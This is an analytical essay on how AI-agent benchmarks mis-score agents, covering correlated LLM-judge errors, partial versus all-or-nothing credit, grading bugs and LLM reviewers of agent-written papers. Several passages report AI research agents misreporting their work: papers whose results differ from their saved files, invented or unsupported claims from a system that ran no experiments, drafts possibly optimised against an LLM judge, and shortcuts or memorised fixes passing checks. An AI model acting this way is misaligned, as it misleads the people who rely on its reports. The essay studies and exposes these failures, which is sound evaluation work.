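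Random errors also average out slowly if they are correlated. In Zhu's experiment, the number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if the errors had been independent. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist items for 25. A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent verdicts:

effective number = K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × φ)

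Here K is the number of verdicts and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Zhu's φ was 0.063, so the ten verdicts on each answer were equivalent to about six independent ones.

Even a small correlation has a large effect on a long rubric. PaperBench's rubrics average 416 requirements. With Zhu's φ, these would count as about 15 independent verdicts, and adding more requirements could not raise that number above 16. The φ for PaperBench is unknown. It may be lower, because requirements in distant branches of a rubric have less in common, or higher, because one misreading can affect several related requirements.

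The same formula applies to repeated grading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to grade the same answers ten times and found that the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Using different models helps more, but less than the number of judges suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges is worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and finds that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

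Rubric judges also tend to make the same errors as one another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges graded 84 cases that another model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. A majority vote would therefore leave most of these errors in the score.

### What the formula gives for PaperBench

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on PaperBench's code requirements and 0.7% on its result requirements, a gap of about 35 points. False passes can have inflated the results score by at most 0.7 points, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the code score.

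The judge's F1 on code was 0.72 in JudgeEval, but many pairs of error rates could produce it. The table assumes that the test replications met 40% of their code requirements, which roughly fits the score for random guessing. It also ignores the rubric weights and assumes the judge made errors on Claude's code at the same rates as in JudgeEval.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Claude's corrected code score |
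|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 14% |
| 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 56% |

Judge errors account for more than half of the reported gap in the top row, and in the bottom row they make the reported gap more than a third smaller than the true one. Since code carries nearly 60% of the weight, Claude's overall score of 21.0% could correspond to a true score from about 9% to 33%.

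Other published scores limit what the judge's error rates could be. As long as a judge passes met requirements more often than unmet ones, the reported score can't be lower than its false-pass rate or higher than its sensitivity. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.0% on code, so the judge's false-pass rate on Gemini's submissions was at most 5.0%. The best human attempts scored 72.4% on code for three papers, so the judge's sensitivity on those attempts was at least 72.4%.

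A judge with both of these properties would have had an F1 of about 0.80 or more on JudgeEval's code requirements, not 0.72. The comparison is rough because the samples are small and the scores are weighted, but it suggests that the judge's error rates differed between weak agents' code, human code and the JudgeEval replications. The false-pass rate on Gemini's code may be low because missing files are easy to fail. Claude wrote more code, which gave the judge more chances to pass something plausible but wrong, so Gemini's rate probably doesn't apply to Claude.

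The published figures therefore don't show whether judge errors widened or narrowed PaperBench's gap between code and results. The most important missing number is the false-pass rate for each type of requirement on each agent's submissions. The false-fail rates and the correlation between errors within a submission are also missing. Starace and colleagues could calculate error rates by type for the JudgeEval replications from their existing human grades, but rates for the agents' submissions would require new human grading.

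## The same runs scored with and without partial credit

Scoring the same runs under two rules keeps the agent, the tasks and the time limit fixed, so the difference between the two scores comes from the rule. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) does this for office and other professional work on a desktop computer. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), half of its 108 tasks take a person more than about 1.6 hours, and the benchmark reports both partial and all-or-nothing completion. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses 82 of the tasks, gives the arithmetic. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1. The partial score is the average of these, and the binary score is the share of tasks that score exactly 1. The difference between them is therefore:

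partial − binary = share of tasks unfinished × average score on the unfinished tasks

An agent that finishes 20% of its tasks and averages 50% on the rest has a partial score of 60%, which is 40 points above its binary score. Those 40 points are all credit for unfinished work. Under the formula, the gap is zero for an agent that achieves nothing or finishes everything and widest for agents in between, so it doesn't shrink steadily as agents improve.

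*PAPERBENCHX* gives each of its 93 reproduction tasks a partial-credit score and counts a task as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%. GPT-6 Astra, run in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had the highest average partial score, 59.08%, but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). Across all the models tested, the average partial score was 49.26% and the average full-reproduction rate was 8.60%. Since Astra's 13 reproduced tasks each scored between 90% and 100%, it must have averaged 52% to 54% on the other 80.

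Easy requirements explain only part of that. Across models, the average score was 62.73% for modeling, 61.83% for execution and 42.91% for validation, which covers reproducing the paper's key results and the evidence needed to verify them. If fixed weights combine these into the average of 49.26%, validation must carry about two thirds of the weight and supply more than half of the points. The large gap between scores with and without partial credit suggests that agents got some of each paper's results but seldom nearly all of them. Average partial scores also varied by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

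### PaperBench by type of requirement

Of PaperBench's scores, the one for Result Match requirements is closest to an outcome check. Comparing it with the Code Development score shows how much credit attempts receive before producing any result. The table gives scores from early 2025 for OpenAI's o1 and for the best human attempts. o1 used IterativeAgent, a scaffold that keeps agents from finishing early.

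| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with IterativeAgent, 20 papers | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The humans' scores fall by 64 points from code to results, compared with 43 points for o1, although the humans did better on all three types. So a wide gap is not unique to AI, and its size in points is a poor measure of how much someone struggles to turn code into results. The ratio between the scores is more informative. The humans' execution score was 28% of their code score, and o1's was 10%.

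Lack of time does not explain o1's low scores, since tripling its limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its overall score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Lack of time probably did lower the human participants' scores. Starace and colleagues estimate that a full replication takes an expert at least several days, and the participants' 48 hours included time when their machines ran experiments unattended.

If the ratio of o1's execution score to its code score had matched the humans' ratio, o1 would have scored about 12% on execution instead of 4.5%. By this estimate, about 8 of the 39 points o1 lost between code and execution reflect weaker skill than the humans had. It lost the other 31 on work where skilled people also lose most of their points. This split is rough because the two rows cover different papers and the judge's errors on code could change either code score considerably.

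How the requirements divide the work also widens the gap. One of Starace and colleagues' example Execution requirements is met only if the evaluation code has run on every combination of model, dataset and training setup in one of the paper's tables. A submission that ran nine of ten combinations would fail it. A typical code requirement covers something much smaller, such as one formula, so partial progress earns points more easily on code than on execution.

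### Code-Dev and the claim to beat human experts

Code-Dev, PaperBench's code-only version, is much cheaper. It needs no graphics processors to run submissions, and grading each one costs about $10. Starace and colleagues also expected agents to need half as much time, which would cut the cost of testing o1 on all 20 papers from $8,000 to $4,000.

They describe Code-Dev as a less robust test and found only a weak correlation between its scores and full PaperBench scores, with r = 0.48 for o1. Squaring this gives 0.23, so o1's code-only scores account for about a quarter of the variation in its full scores. The fitted line is:

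full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points

o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, for which the line gives 24.5%, almost exactly its full score of 24.4%. That is no surprise, because a fitted line passes through the averages of its data. The slope is also hard to interpret as evidence that good code leads to good results. Code requirements are part of the full score, so the two scores would rise together even if better code never produced a single extra result.

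Later systems score far higher on Code-Dev. *DeepCode* (2025) reports 73.5% ± 2.8 on all 20 papers. Two papers from August 2026 report slightly higher scores, 73.7% in *ReproAgent* (2026) and 75.09% in *DeepRepro* (2026). *DeepCode* and *DeepRepro* also claim that their systems outperform PaperBench's human experts.

DeepCode's claim rests on the papers that humans attempted, where it averaged 75.9% ± 4.5 and the best human attempts scored 72.4%. The 3.5-point lead is smaller than the stated uncertainty. The human score also covers only the code from an attempt to replicate the whole paper. The participants spent some of their 48 hours running experiments, while a system built for Code-Dev can spend all its time on code that nobody will run. DeepRepro finishes a paper in about an hour and a half, which is impressive if the code works, but the score doesn't show whether it does.

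The human scores roughly show how much a code-only lead adds on the full benchmark. The best human attempts scored 41.4% overall. If fixed weights combine their scores for the three types, code must have between 40% and 51% of the weight on those papers. DeepCode's 75.9% on code would then add 31 to 39 points to its overall score, so it would still need some points for execution or results to pass the humans.

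Code-Dev scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to research skill. The original code for almost all of PaperBench's papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned it in training. Comparisons in later papers can also mislead. *ReproAgent* lists PaperBench's original scaffolds at 19.8% and 16.2% and reports its own score of 73.7% as a gain of 53.9 points over the better scaffold. The older figures came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ReproAgent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older figures also appear to be scores on the full benchmark, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 21.0% and 16.1% with the same scaffolds. On code requirements alone, it scored 35.4% with the simpler scaffold. Measured against that score, the gain would be about 38 points, and the newer model would account for some of it.

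Some of the improvement comes from the scaffold. On a subset of five papers, DeepCode scored 84.8%, while Claude Code and Cursor, two commercial coding tools running the same underlying model, scored 58.7% and 58.4%. Better planning and more checking could make the code correct more often, or could only make the repository look more complete. Running the submissions on PaperBench's full benchmark would largely show which happened, because a system that implements 75% of the requirements correctly should score far higher than o1's 4.5% on execution.

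### RECLAIM's two thresholds

For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues count a run as a reproduction if it scores at least 8 out of 10. They also count the runs that score at least 6, which is a partial result or better. To get a 6, an agent normally has to have run the right experiment and measured the right quantity, with records that show where the number came from.

On the 33 papers released without trained weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, achieved at least a partial result on 22 (67%) and reproduced nine (27%). Muse Spark 1.2 achieved at least a partial result on 23 and also reproduced nine. MiniMax-M2.7 achieved at least a partial result on nine and reproduced five (15%). Counting partial results as successes therefore raises the success rate by 39 percentage points for DeepSeek, 42 for Muse Spark and 12 for MiniMax. The increase is smallest for MiniMax because it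 seldom got far enough to earn partial credit. When it did, it reproduced the result more than half of the time, compared with about 40% for the two stronger agents.

The lower threshold separates the agents more clearly. With 33 papers each, the gap of 22 to nine at that threshold is very unlikely to be luck, while the gap of nine to five in reproductions easily could be. Salunkhe and colleagues see the higher partial rate as evidence of an emerging ability to complete a reproduction. The figures fit that view, but they would also fit agents that have become good at setting up experiments and still fail at the steps needed to get the final number right.

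Unsuccessful runs used 29% of their computing allowance on average, so the agents did not fail because they ran out of time. The researchers estimated that the 100 target experiments need about 1,154 H100 hours in total, or roughly 4,600 for four agents, but the agents used 1,888 between them. Unless the estimates are much too high, many of the experiments never ran at full size. On the 12 papers with the largest allowance, the agents used 6.2% of it and succeeded in one run out of 48. Some of these papers may be harder, as Salunkhe and colleagues suggest, but stopping with most of the allowance unused is also a poor decision that reflects the agent's skill.

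Grading also explains some of the gap, because near misses count as partial results and the results depend on where the upper threshold is set. Most of the reproductions scored exactly 8, so raising that threshold by one mark would cut the overall reproduction rate from 18% to 5%.

The average mark is a looser measure than either threshold. DeepSeek reproduced 27% of the papers but averaged 5.13 out of 10, which could easily be read as half the work done. The most common mark among graded runs was 4, given to attempts that ran something but fell well short. Across all 400 runs, about 63% of the marks went to runs that did not reproduce the result.

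### ResearchFlow-Eval's stages and claims

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on a whole research project. Its main task comes from SPINT, a published method for decoding movement from brain recordings when the recorded neurons change between sessions. Each system gets a research brief and data, then works through seven stages, from the literature review to a finished paper. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded two runs of each system. The table gives the averages.

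| Part of the project | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Design and planning | 60.9 |
| Experimental execution | 42.2 |
| – Writing the modules | 56.8 |
| – Running the code | 41.8 |
| – Quality of the results | 26.8 |
| – Completion of the claims | 43.3 |
| Analysis and writing | 45.7 |

The judges also gave a strict verdict on ten claims that the project had to establish, each with a criterion fixed before any system ran. Four concern the method, such as giving the same output when the neurons are listed in a different order. Six concern experimental results, such as beating every baseline on all three subjects. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 found that 14 of the 90 claims met their criteria, 13 of the 36 about the method and only one of the 54 about results.

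The score for completing claims covers the same claims in the same runs, but it gives each claim partial credit on a scale from 0 to 4. A properly run experiment whose result misses the criterion gets 3, so a system could score 75% without establishing any of the claims. Partial credit is reasonable because a careful negative result is real research, but the two scores measure different things.

| Run and judge | Completion of claims, with partial credit | Claims that met their criteria |
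|---|---|---|
| First run, Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 14 of 90 (16%) |
| First run, GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 5 of 90 (6%) |
| Second run, Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 16 of 90 (18%) |
| Second run, GPT-6 Astra | 39% | 9 of 90 (10%) |

On the first run, the two judges gave nearly the same partial credit, but one accepted almost three times as many claims as the other. A strict rule does not protect against a noisy judge, because a small disagreement near the threshold changes the verdict.

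The second run contains scores that the published rules don't allow. Claude Opus 5 gave the Codex runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra full marks for completing claims, but found that only three of the ten claims in each met their criteria. The rules allow a 4 only if the criterion is met, so a run with three met claims can earn at most 82.5%. Either the marks or the verdicts must be wrong. Claude Code's second run, with 95% and three claims met, also exceeds this limit. As a judge, GPT-6 Astra found three claims met in each of the two Codex runs too, but gave them 55% and 57.5%, which suggests that Claude Opus 5's marks were too high. The GPT-6 Astra run scored 92.3 overall under one judge and 63.5 under the other. The marks for claim completion and result quality account for about 14 points of that 29-point difference.

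To find out where the systems lose points, Jiang and colleagues also ran three of them one stage at a time. Each stage started from documents based on the original paper, so the agent running the experiments received a good plan instead of its own. Over two runs and two judges, the three agents met the criteria in 70 of 120 verdicts (58%), compared with 23 (19%) when they did the whole project themselves. Starting each stage from these documents therefore removed about half of the failures.

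Some of that improvement comes from better planning, but some comes from the paper's plan revealing what the judge will check. In a full run, the system never sees the criteria and writes its own claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested its decoder with 70% of the neurons, while the hidden criterion specified 20%. It also timed the decoder on one subject's data when the criterion covered three. These experiments were reasonable but failed because they differed from the original paper's, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may undervalue valid alternatives. Other failures reflected real weaknesses in the same system's decoder, which did worse than one of the system's own baselines on one subject and, with little calibration data, worse than a trivial predictor on two.

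The time limit had little effect. A full run could last 72 hours, but the longest in the first round took under 21 hours. Codex with GPT-5.5 stopped after 18 minutes.

The 19-point gap between planning and execution is harder to interpret than the gap between partial credit and claims met. Planning and execution use different rubrics, so 60 for a plan and 42 for an experiment are not on the same scale. A stricter rubric for literature reviews could shrink the gap. Its direction is fairly robust, since execution scored lower on average under both judges in both runs.

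### Whether the ranking changes

An agent's rank, which matters to people choosing between agents, can stay the same under a different scoring rule even when scores fall sharply. RECLAIM's four agents rank in the same order by average score and by papers reproduced, but the top two swap places within the groups of papers.

| Papers released with | DeepSeek, average mark | Muse Spark, average mark | DeepSeek, reproduced | Muse Spark, reproduced |
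|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights (34) | 5.29 | 5.47 | 14 | 9 |
| Code and data, no weights (33) | 5.45 | 5.85 | 9 | 9 |
| No code (33) | 4.64 | 3.67 | 4 | 5 |
| All papers (100) | 5.13 | 5.00 | 27 | 23 |

On papers whose authors released everything, Muse Spark has a higher average than DeepSeek but five fewer reproductions. One reason may be that Muse Spark measured the wrong released model or file in 15 of its 100 runs, a mistake that can produce a wrong number even in a well-documented run. On papers without code, DeepSeek's average is almost a full mark higher than Muse Spark's, but it has one fewer reproduction. Each agent attempted each paper once, and Salunkhe and colleagues decline to rank agents this close together within a group. Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7 are behind the top two under either scoring rule.

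The changes are larger in ResearchFlow-Eval. The table covers the four agents that did the full project for both of its source papers. The second paper, on a small time-series forecasting model called FITS, has 11 claims, and the figures for it come from one run and one judge.

| Agent | SPINT, overall score | SPINT, claims met in 40 verdicts | FITS, overall score | FITS, claims met out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
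| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 70.6 | 10 | 52.4 | 0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 | 9 | 75.6 | 11 |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 59.5 | 13 | 61.4 | 2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 57.2 | 6 | 35.5 | 0 |

On SPINT, Kimi Code ranks third by overall score and first by claims met, though its lead of three verdicts out of 40 is small. The other three agents stay in the same order. On FITS, the four agents keep their order, except that the last two tie at zero, but the order changes among systems outside the table. DeepScientist, which organizes research with its own workflow, scored 38.0 overall and met four claims, while ARIS, which adds research skills to Codex, scored 55.9 and met none. A reader looking for evidence for the claims would prefer DeepScientist, but the judge also gave it zero for writing modules and for running code, which is hard to reconcile with meeting four claims.

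PaperBench has a similar reversal, though it depends on scores close to zero. o1 with IterativeAgent beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the simpler scaffold on code requirements (43.3% to 35.4%) and overall (24.4% to 21.0%), but Claude led on Result Match (0.7% to 0.0%). A benchmark that counted only results would have ranked Claude first by less than one point.

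## Errors in end-to-end scores

Comparing an agent's scores with and without partial credit is useful only if the strict score is accurate. An outcome check can fail good work and pass bad work, just as an LLM judge can. The earlier formula for judge errors also applies to outcome checks, with completed tasks in place of met requirements. Checks that fail good work make the gap between subtask scores and end-to-end scores look too wide, and checks that pass bad work make it look too narrow.

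### Good work that fails the check

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code released with a published paper and recover its results. Its scores appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by Princeton researchers. HAL's page for the *Claude Code* scaffold gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 77.78% on the hardest version. According to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the maintainers fixed a few grading errors by scoring answers by hand and then, in December 2025, declared the benchmark solved. The news site Aigazine gives the corrected score as 95%.

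HAL's scores for Claude Code on this test are all multiples of 1/45, so it probably has 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 would then have passed 35 under automatic grading and about 43 after the correction. If none of the passes were wrong, automatic grading passed only about 81% of the successful reproductions.

The correction also affects comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.22% with the same scaffold under automatic grading. That is 33 points below the corrected score of 95%, but the difference was 16 points when both models were graded automatically. Some of Sonnet's failures may also have been grading errors.

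Some errors may have come from how CORE-Bench's authors set the tolerance. They ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should usually fall. For three runs, the usual formula is:

interval = mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ mean ± 5 × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results. Runs that gave 74.8%, 75.0% and 75.2% would produce an interval from 74% to 76%. But if all three gave exactly 75.0%, the interval would shrink to a single value, and a correct answer with an extra decimal place could fail. Even when the formula works as intended, it rejects about one correct run in 20, so a perfect agent would fail about two of 45 tasks if each had one noisy result.

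The tolerance matters more when the agent has to train a model. In the invented image classifier example, suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the check fails any run more than 0.5 points below the published figure. The share of faithful runs that fail depends on how that figure was chosen.

| Published figure | Faithful runs that fail |
|---|---|
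| Average over many training runs | 16% |
| One training run | 24% |
| Best of three training runs | 45% |

A wider tolerance would fail fewer faithful runs, but it might pass a model trained without the method. If the method adds one point of accuracy and the published figure averages many runs, a tolerance of 0.5 points would pass 16% of models trained without the method, and a tolerance of one point would pass half. Averaging four runs of the agent's code and keeping the 0.5-point tolerance would cut both errors to about 2%, but it would take four times as much computing.

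RECLAIM has this problem on a larger scale, because Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell which of its 76 faithful near misses were due to random variation. Counting all 76 as successes would raise the reproduction rate from 18% to 37%.

The true overall rate is probably much closer to 18%. When a paper came with trained weights, the agent only had to evaluate the model, so random seeds should have mattered less. But 24 of these 136 runs (18%) were still near misses of this kind, compared with 37 of 132 (28%) when the agent had to train the model. If the extra ten percentage points came entirely from training noise, about 14 runs failed by bad luck, and counting them as successes would raise the overall rate to about 22%. This is a rough estimate, because training also gives agents more chances to make mistakes.

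Some other failures may have little to do with research skill. Salunkhe and colleagues traced five of MiniMax's eight installation failures on papers with full releases to software packages with no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors. DeepSeek had the same problem and, in one case, built the missing package from source. It is therefore reasonable to count these failures against MiniMax if the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can finish the job, but they don't show that MiniMax misunderstood the papers.

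The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code. Those papers differ from RECLAIM's, so 64% is not a human baseline for RECLAIM. But it suggests that even a competent researcher could not reproduce some published results, and an outcome check would count those as failures by the agent.

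### Bad work that passes the check

Automatic tests can pass incorrect code if they don't cover the case where it fails. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs in software projects and runs tests taken from the original fix. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites an audit, UTBoost, which found that weak tests let wrong fixes pass and that adding tests changed the ranking of agents. An LLM judge that noticed the error in such a fix would give it a lower score than the tests did, and a reader who trusted the tests would conclude that the judge was too strict.

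A check can also pass an agent that has done nothing. In TAU-bench's airline tasks, a customer-service agent handles flight reservations for a simulated customer, and the grader compares the final reservation database with the correct one. Some tasks only require the agent to look something up, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can pass them without looking anything up.

Checking a reproduced number has a similar weakness, because the number doesn't show how the agent got it. RECLAIM's auditor should catch copied numbers, but the papers came out before the agents, so the agents may have seen the released code in training. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that a memorised fix would count as a reproduction and could inflate results for papers with released code.

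*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists shortcuts among the problems that CORE-Bench's accuracy score misses, so the corrected 95% could still include passes that agents earned without doing the intended work. People who submit a result have more reason to look for correct answers that the grader marked wrong than for wrong answers that it marked correct. Corrections prompted by their complaints will therefore tend to raise scores.

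### When the check never runs

Some errors come from the software around the check. Liu audited HAL's results for TAU-bench's airline tasks, where nine models had each run in both the Tool-Calling scaffold, written for the benchmark, and the Generalist scaffold, designed for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involved the database, the Generalist scaffold scored 13 points lower.

TAU-bench grades an episode only after the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. As a result, the grader ran on only 51% of its episodes, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, and HAL recorded the ungraded episodes as failures.

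Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions in the missing episodes and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap with Tool-Calling, whose score barely changed. The Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, down from eight, but most of the differences were small.

Most of the increase came from tasks that pass if the database is unchanged. On tasks where the agent had to change a reservation, the Generalist improved only from 0.28 to 0.33. These gains are more convincing because all 23 newly passing episodes contained the required change. The corrected comparison is fairer because the same rule now applies to both scaffolds, but the rule is still generous, so their scores of about 0.43 may overstate how often the agents solved the customer's problem.

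This kind of error would create a gap between subtask and end-to-end scores even if an LLM judge made no mistakes. A judge grading each step from the transcript would give credit for work in the ungraded episodes, while the end-to-end score for those episodes would be zero. PaperBench's rule for missing scripts can have a similar effect on an agent that runs a good experiment but forgets to save the script. That agent failed to follow the task's instructions, but it was able to run the experiment.

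HAL's records could also mislead an LLM judge. TAU-bench's grader carries out the reference solution to work out the correct final state, and the software added these actions to the agent's own list. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had taken no actions, but the list contained the complete reference solution. A judge that relied on those lists would give the agent full credit for work it never did.

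Regrading old runs can introduce new errors. Liu regraded runs of τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, using several versions of its grading software. The software misidentified the type of agent in four files of telecom tasks and rebuilt the test environment without the tools the simulated customer needed. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed a result. In the banking tasks, a correct and publicly announced fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

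HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings on their leaderboard within about five weeks and added warnings to it, but they did not change the archived scores. The audit covered only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that errors in a strict score can be as large as the differences people use the score to measure.

### LLM reviewers that read only the paper

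Some research agents choose their own question and write a paper about it. These agents have no published number to reproduce, so developers often ask an LLM to review the paper as a conference referee would and use the review score as the end-to-end score. If that score is too high, it can hide a gap between writing a convincing paper and doing sound research.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* with a system called ResearchArena. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for 117 papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an LLM tool, scored the manuscripts on the 0–10 scale of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs.

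| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

The last column, based on the researchers' own inspection, covers papers whose reported results or experimental settings differed from the files the agent had saved. When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42. Its lead over Codex fell from 0.52 to 0.09 when reviewers could also see the files. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

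The drop in scores doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the files, because the second review also used different models and instructions. A cleaner experiment would give the same reviewer each paper with and without its files. The agents also reviewed their own papers, and it is unclear whether this affected the scores. The human inspection focused on whether papers were accurate and their experiments adequate, and did not assess novelty. The mismatch rates are the strongest evidence, because anyone can check a paper's numbers against its results file.

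The Stanford reviewer was also poor at distinguishing good human-written papers from weak ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR papers. They read its reviews and judged that it would have accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. Its average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' average scores differed by 1.52.

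By the same measure, the reviewer accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of the human papers that ICLR rejected. Correcting the 41% with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.41 − 0.52) ÷ (0.76 − 0.52), or −46%. A negative percentage is impossible here, so the reviewer's error rates on human papers don't carry over to Claude Code's. The reviewer could therefore have accepted 41% even if none of Claude Code's papers were good enough.

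*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference between LLM and human reviewers. The system wrote 15 papers without human help, five with each of three models, and ten PhD students reviewed three papers each. LLM reviewers gave the papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, slightly above the average of about 5.9 for accepted NeurIPS papers. The students gave them an average of 3.8.

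| Model that wrote the papers | LLM reviewers | PhD students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 |

The two groups ranked the models in opposite orders. The differences between models are small and each paper had only about two student reviews, so the human order could easily change in another sample. But these results don't support the idea that a reviewer with inflated scores still ranks systems correctly.

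Agent Laboratory also used an LLM reviewer to score drafts as it wrote and revised them. This could have favoured drafts with features that LLM reviewers score highly, whether or not the research improved. If so, part of the 2.3-point difference comes from optimising against the judge, and reviewers that were not used in the writing might give lower scores.

LLM reviewers appear much more accurate in tests on human-written papers. The reviewer that Schmidgall and colleagues adapted had matched the accept or reject decision for 65% of 500 ICLR papers, compared with 66% for human reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 69% for a newer automated reviewer and 66% for humans. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer gets right, so guessing would score 50%.

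Matching human reviewers on this measure is a low bar. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers of human papers also usually assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe, but a reviewer with only the manuscript can't check whether an agent did.

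In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers to six research systems. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, and three LLM reviewers assessed the 37 that were long enough. Human reviewers then read the ten that the LLMs accepted and mostly rated them between "borderline reject" and "reject".

The overall ratings from the LLM and human reviewers had a correlation of 0.29, which could be due to chance with ten papers. Their scores for soundness and size of contribution agreed much better, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.84. This suggests that LLM reviewers can recognise which papers are relatively sound but still accept papers too easily. No human reviewed the 27 rejected papers, so it is unknown how many good papers the LLM reviewers missed. Using only accepted papers also narrows the range of quality, which tends to weaken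 correlations.

Human reviewers who saw only the manuscripts may also have missed some invented claims. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, yet reviewers found invented or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of any system with accepted papers. Some of its papers might not have depended on experiments, but the low rate is still a reason to doubt that humans or LLMs can reliably detect invented claims from a manuscript alone.

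### Review by the original researchers

Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about controlling the personas of language models and the other about detecting when tabular data has changed. The agent couldn't look up the answers because the papers were not public. It worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. One author from each paper then reviewed the agent's version.

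Both authors rejected the agent's paper. The persona paper got a 2 and the tabular-data paper a 1, on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers criticised small or hand-picked datasets, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and unclear writing. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

The agents did much better on the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the results came in, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

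The researchers who rejected the papers were impressed by the literature reviews and the agents' ability to run large experiments, and noted that the agents' initial ideas resembled their own. A rubric that gave points for each of these would have produced a high score, and many of the points would have been correct. This is evidence that a gap between subtask scores and performance on the whole task can exist without LLM judges or generous rubrics.

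The agents had access to several LLM reviewers. One of them, the Stanford tool from the ResearchArena study, recommended acceptance for early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer, which could see only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It found many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.

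The strict reviewer may not have been more accurate than the lenient one. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked perfect. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured the reviewer's accuracy.

The human verdicts have limitations too. The reviewers judged only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. They had also spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), two members of the team note that they are known for a particular position in the debate about automated AI research, which could have influenced the study. The team included collaborators with other views and released the reviews and most of the records so that others can check them. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced similar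 failures, which makes it less likely that the first scaffold caused the original ones.

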